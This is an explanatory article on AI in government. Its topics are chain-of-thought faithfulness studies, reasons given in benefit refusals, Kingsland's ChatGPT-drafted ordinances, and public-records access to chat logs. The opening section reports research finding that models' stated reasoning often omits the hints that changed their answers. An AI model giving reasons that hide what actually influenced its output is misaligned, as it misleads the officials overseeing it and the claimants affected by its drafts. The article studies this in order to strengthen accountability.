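An LLM's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. An agency may still be tempted to paste that reasoning into a refusal letter, because it is convincing and takes only seconds to generate.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. A hint might be a remark that a professor favoured option C, or an answer hidden in a file's metadata. When the hint led a model to change its answer, the researchers checked whether its stated reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

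A benefits file can contain hints too, such as "probably not genuine", written by a caseworker on an earlier claim. This note could influence the assistant, which could then cite only the woman's rent receipts in its reasons. She would have no chance to answer the accusation, because she wouldn't know it had affected the outcome.

In the Anthropic study, rewarding a model for correct answers made its reasoning mention the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

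Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found far fewer problems in a different test, which planted no hints (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one, yet models sometimes wrote plausible arguments for both answers. The researchers found systematic patterns of this kind in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

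The same Claude model looks very unreliable in one study and almost perfectly reliable in the other. The Anthropic figure covers only cases where a planted hint had changed the answer, while the other study looked for one type of contradiction in ordinary factual questions. Neither percentage measures how often the reasons given for refusing a benefit would be incomplete. Both studies also tested models that are now old, so an agency would need to test its current assistant on its own files.

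#### Reasons from rules and facts

Reasons based on cited rules and facts don't depend on the model's explanation of its own output. If the regulation requires savings below 10,000 and the woman's bank statement shows 12,000, she isn't eligible, regardless of why the assistant drafted a refusal. She can check the statement, a tribunal can check the regulation, and an officer can adopt the reasons after verifying them.

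They are weaker where the law leaves room for judgement, such as when an officer may waive the savings limit. The assistant could recommend against a waiver because of the caseworker's note, but justify the recommendation by accurately describing the woman's income. The explanation would then contain only true facts but omit the note that determined the outcome. This risk would be lower if the officer decided before opening the draft, as Nevada's referees could.

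The office can also test for hidden influences by changing one thing in a closed case and running the assistant again. If eight out of ten runs without the note give a waiver instead of a refusal, while repeat runs with the note still give a refusal, the note probably matters. The same method would show whether a foreign name affects the result. For a rule engine, one run is enough, because the same facts always give the same outcome.

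Cited rules and facts can show that a refusal is justified, but an agency needs the log to give the explanation of the AI's role that Article 86 requires. An LLM's stated reasoning is a poor substitute for either the cited rules and facts or the log.

### One refusal under both schemes

Suppose an office refuses the woman's claim on 10 January 2028. She works 16 hours a week and rents her flat, but the assistant reads 12,000 in savings on her bank statement and drafts a refusal. Officer 14 signs it. The first column below is for an EU office whose system must already comply with the Act, and the second is for a Canadian federal department whose system is at Level III.

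| Duty | EU office | Canadian department |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her about the AI | Yes | Yes, before the decision |
| Record the case | Automatic logs that make the system's working traceable | Documentation of the system's decisions |
| Keep the record | At least six months, normally | As other federal rules require |
| Involve a person | A trained overseer who can reject the draft | An officer who makes the final decision |
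| Give reasons | On request under Article 86; other law may require them anyway | With the refusal |

A short letter could meet most of what she needs under either scheme:

> We refused your claim because your bank statement of 3 January shows savings of 12,000. Rule 4 requires savings below 10,000. You met the rules on hours and rent, and would have qualified with savings below the limit. An AI assistant read your documents and drafted this letter. An officer checked the figure against your statement and made the decision. You can appeal within 30 days.

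The letter states the rule, the deciding fact and what would have changed the result, and it separates the assistant's work from the officer's. None of it comes from the model's stated reasoning. The office would still need to be able to prove the sentence about the officer. If the log shows that officer 14 signed four seconds after opening the draft and never opened the bank statement, that sentence is false. In the EU, the woman could then argue that the decision was effectively automated. In Canada, the department could point to an officer's signature, but it would struggle to show that a person had made the final decision.

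Suppose the assistant misread the statement and she has only 1,200 in savings. She can see the mistake immediately because the letter gives the figure. If the letter had said only "you do not meet the financial conditions", she might have assumed the office was right, even with the same officer's signature and the same right of appeal.

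## Kingsland, Georgia, and chat logs as public records

Agencies usually don't release records that could contradict an official's account of a review, but the reporter Steven Hsieh obtained such records from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. He had sent more than 150 public-records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. According to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), some governments refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager, exported the history of his free ChatGPT account, which held 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

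### From a prompt to a council vote

Spell often does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer or a grant writer. In December 2025 he had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He gave ChatGPT a set of rules proposed in another Georgia county and typed, "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026, after one member praised the work and admitted they didn't know who had done it.

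Other rules took even less effort. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) and Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) summarise several of them:

| Document | Work in ChatGPT | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-discrimination policy (Title VI) | One prompt | Passed four days later with only the contact details changed |
| Rules, fees and a guide on water backflow | One prompt, then "yes" to each further offer; about three minutes | Approved almost unchanged two weeks later |
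| Data centre ordinance | A request to rewrite another county's proposal, then further edits | Passed in under three months, later rescinded |

The backflow session shows how a chatbot can widen the scope of a law. ChatGPT wrote a first draft, then offered to turn it into a full ordinance, add a resolution on fees and write a guide for staff and customers. Guillaud (2026), in *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?*, reports that Spell first replied "yes" 40 seconds after the offer. From April 2025, ChatGPT ended more than half of its replies to him by proposing a next step. He didn't always accept, but the idea of a separate fee resolution came from ChatGPT, and nobody could learn that from the ordinance.

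Some details were wrong. The data centre ordinance allowed large sites in "heavy industrial" zones, which Kingsland's code doesn't have. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the water superintendent told Hsieh a $25 annual fee should have been a one-time charge, and didn't recognise another fee. When Hsieh asked what some terms in a different resolution referred to, Spell replied that he would have to ask ChatGPT.

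The data centre ordinance also let the city manager waive a requirement for closed-loop cooling. A log can show whether an official asked for a power like that or the chatbot added it, which matters to anyone who suspects the official of self-interest.

### "Human review" and a three-minute session

Spell told Hsieh that he and his staff review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as is if it needs no changes. The AI Governance Institute treats the short sessions as an example of oversight failing in practice, though the log alone doesn't prove that oversight failed.

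The chat log shows what Spell typed, when he typed it, and how much of ChatGPT's wording reached the city code. But the three minutes it covers are only the length of the chat. The city approved the backflow package two weeks later, and Spell or his staff could have reviewed a printed copy in between. Unchanged text doesn't prove that nobody read it either, since a standard anti-discrimination policy may need only new contact details.

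The mistakes are better evidence. Anyone who compared the data centre rules with the city's zoning code should have noticed the missing district, and the water superintendent recognised the wrong fee when a reporter asked about it. Either the right people didn't review the drafts or they missed the errors. The log can't show which, but the review was ineffective in both cases.

The council's vote was a second human approval, but nobody had told the members that ChatGPT wrote the text. A member who assumed that a colleague had adapted the rules to Kingsland would have had less reason to check them. Kingsland also had no documented policy on AI.

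The city also skipped a public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Spell maintains this ordinance may not have needed one. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park open to data centres. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, when he met a local river conservation group. While working on a follow-up email that day, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". The prompt shows he was worried about how the email sounded, but not whether the city had broken the law. In May the city considered suspending the ordinance for 90 days, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), and the council later rescinded it.

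Like the benefits office's claim about its letters, the city's claim of human review would be testable only if the city defined a review in advance and recorded it outside the chat. AI Governance Institute suggests requiring at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off for each AI draft, but an edit as trivial as moving a comma would meet that requirement. The water superintendent's signature on a specific version of the fee table would be more useful.

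Kingsland is also a single case, and perhaps an unusual one, because its manager handed over everything while most governments sent nothing. An export leaves out any sessions the user has deleted, although Spell's release of such an embarrassing prompt suggests that he didn't delete any first.

### Whether a conversation with a chatbot is a public record

No US court had published a ruling on public access to officials' AI chats by September 2026, according to media lawyer Steve Zansberg in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). Zansberg expects courts to treat chats like emails and text messages, asking whether the chat is a public record and, if so, whether the agency has shown that an exemption applies.

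Agencies have differed on whether to release chat logs. In 2025 the Texas Department of Transportation and two cities in Washington State released employees' conversations with ChatGPT. The Washington logs included work on a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting a Native American nation's grant application (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). About half of the letter came word for word from ChatGPT. The federal housing department refused to release the prompts and replies it had used in making policy, and Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's chats.

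Both refusals relied on the deliberative process exemption, which protects officials' discussions before a decision. The exemption is reasonable because officials who expect to see every half-formed question in a newspaper may stop asking, or may ask somewhere that leaves no official record. But this argument is weaker when an agency adopts a chatbot's draft almost word for word, because the chat may then be the only evidence of whether anyone deliberated.

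Legal privilege may not protect the chats either. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege didn't cover a defendant's communications with an AI chatbot. The case didn't involve public records, but the ruling could weaken a privilege claim by an official who asked a chatbot for legal advice.

Britain's position is clearer. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's freedom of information regulator, states in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that the law covers both the prompts and the output when staff use AI for work. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search them when a request covers them. It can't withhold a reply just for being inaccurate, though the usual exemptions still apply. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of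 Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* takes a similar view of North Carolina's law, with exceptions for confidential material such as social services records.

Because people can't see a record once the agency has deleted it, the ICO tells authorities to move official information out of the AI tool into their own records system and set a retention period. The US National Archives takes a narrower view of what counts as a record, which gives agencies more freedom to delete chats before anyone asks for them.

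### When staff use their own accounts

Officials usually can't avoid these laws by using a private account. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2017, in a case against the city of San José, that messages about public business can be public records even on an employee's personal account. The ICO applies the same principle to private email and WhatsApp, as johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister's ChatGPT prompts* explains.

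Finding the records is harder. Kingsland had to rely on Spell to export his own chat history. If he had deleted it, or left the job and ignored the request, the city might have had nothing to release. When an agency asks an employee to search a private account, it lets the person under scrutiny decide which records to turn over.

In its *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines*, San José now tells staff to create an AI account used only for city work and to record their use on a form. The separate account keeps personal chats, such as medical questions, apart from work on draft ordinances, but the employee may still control the password. A government-managed workspace protects the records better, though someone still has to decide who may read them.

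### The Massachusetts assistant

Massachusetts announced in February 2026 that it would give ChatGPT to about 40,000 executive-branch employees. The workspace is closed to the public, and the contract bars OpenAI from training its models on the data. Jason Snyder, the state's technology secretary, told the news site CommonWealth Beacon that managers can't see what their staff type: "I don't have access to their queries and prompts." According to *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees*, the logs are open to review only when needed, through proper legal and administrative processes.

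Snyder also promised a "human at the helm", meaning that a person will review anything the assistant helps produce before the public receives it. Spell made the same claim on a much smaller scale. Managers can't test this promise from the prompts. An auditor with access to the logs could compare ChatGPT's drafts with the letters that went out, as Hsieh did with the ordinances, but would have the same difficulty proving that someone had read them.

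There are sound reasons to restrict access. Caseworkers and benefits staff may need to enter medical histories, tax records or housing details. Restricting access also protects employees, who may avoid asking basic questions or switch to personal accounts if their managers read every prompt. One bill before the legislature would limit employers' use of AI for surveillance. Another would require state agencies to audit AI tools for discriminatory impact, which is hard to do without some information about the people affected.

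The conflict is sharper with a separate tool used on calls about food benefits. The Shoestring's *Massachusetts' AI program is more than meets the eye* (2026) reports that the tool transcribes each call and writes a summary, which the caseworker can edit before saving it to the caller's file. The state keeps the summary but not the full transcript. Callers can opt out. The tool had handled about 400 calls by April 2026.

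If a caller says she has 1,200 in savings and the summary records 12,000, the caseworker who just heard the call may notice the error. If the caseworker misses it, a reviewer who opens the file six months later will find a plausible but wrong figure and no transcript to check it against.

But a transcript could harm her in other ways. Callers may mention an illness or their immigration status, and the federal government has demanded personal data on every food benefit recipient, including immigration status. A federal judge has ruled against those demands twice, but it is unclear whether the demands could extend to AI summaries. A state that never stores the transcript can't be forced to hand it over. Hacking is another concern. In *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*, Smith (2026) followed up with officials about data security after several AI hacking incidents.

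### Keeping a log and releasing it

Each way of protecting the caller has a different cost for an auditor:

| Measure | Benefit to the caller | Cost to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the log after a fixed period | Nobody can leak or demand it later | No evidence for late complaints |
| Remove personal details before storage | Readers can't easily identify her | May not be able to tell which facts the assistant used |
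| Keep only a summary | Some private remarks disappear | Can't find what the summary left out or got wrong |
| Restrict access to the full log | Few people read it | None, if the rules let the auditor in |

Restricting access preserves the most evidence, but it protects the caller only while the restrictions hold. GOV.UK Chat combines restricted access with deletion after 12 months.

An agency can also keep the full log and release a redacted copy. That works for a request about one ordinance, but it is slow for a whole account. At five minutes per session, redacting Kingsland's 1,974 sessions would take about 165 hours, or four working weeks. The public also has a stronger claim to see how an official drafted a law than to read a stranger's questions about benefits, so agencies would do well to store the two kinds of log separately.

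An independent official can sometimes inspect records that the public can't see. Massachusetts withheld all details of 31 of the 40 AI uses it had catalogued, along with technical logs that could have confirmed its claims about handling personal data. After The Shoestring appealed, the state's supervisor of public records ordered the technology office to let her inspect the records privately. She could then decide whether the refusal was lawful without exposing anyone's data in the meantime.

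Private inspection can't replace records that the state never made. None of the nine AI uses that the state did disclose had a recorded privacy assessment, although the spreadsheet had fields for one. The plan for the call tool's interaction data was still "to be defined" after the tool had gone into use.

The state could keep each call transcript under restricted access until the appeal deadline passes, and accept the risk of a federal demand or a leak until then. If it considers that risk too high, it could send the caller the summary right after the call. She could then correct 12,000 to 1,200 while she still remembered what she had said, and the state wouldn't have to store a transcript.
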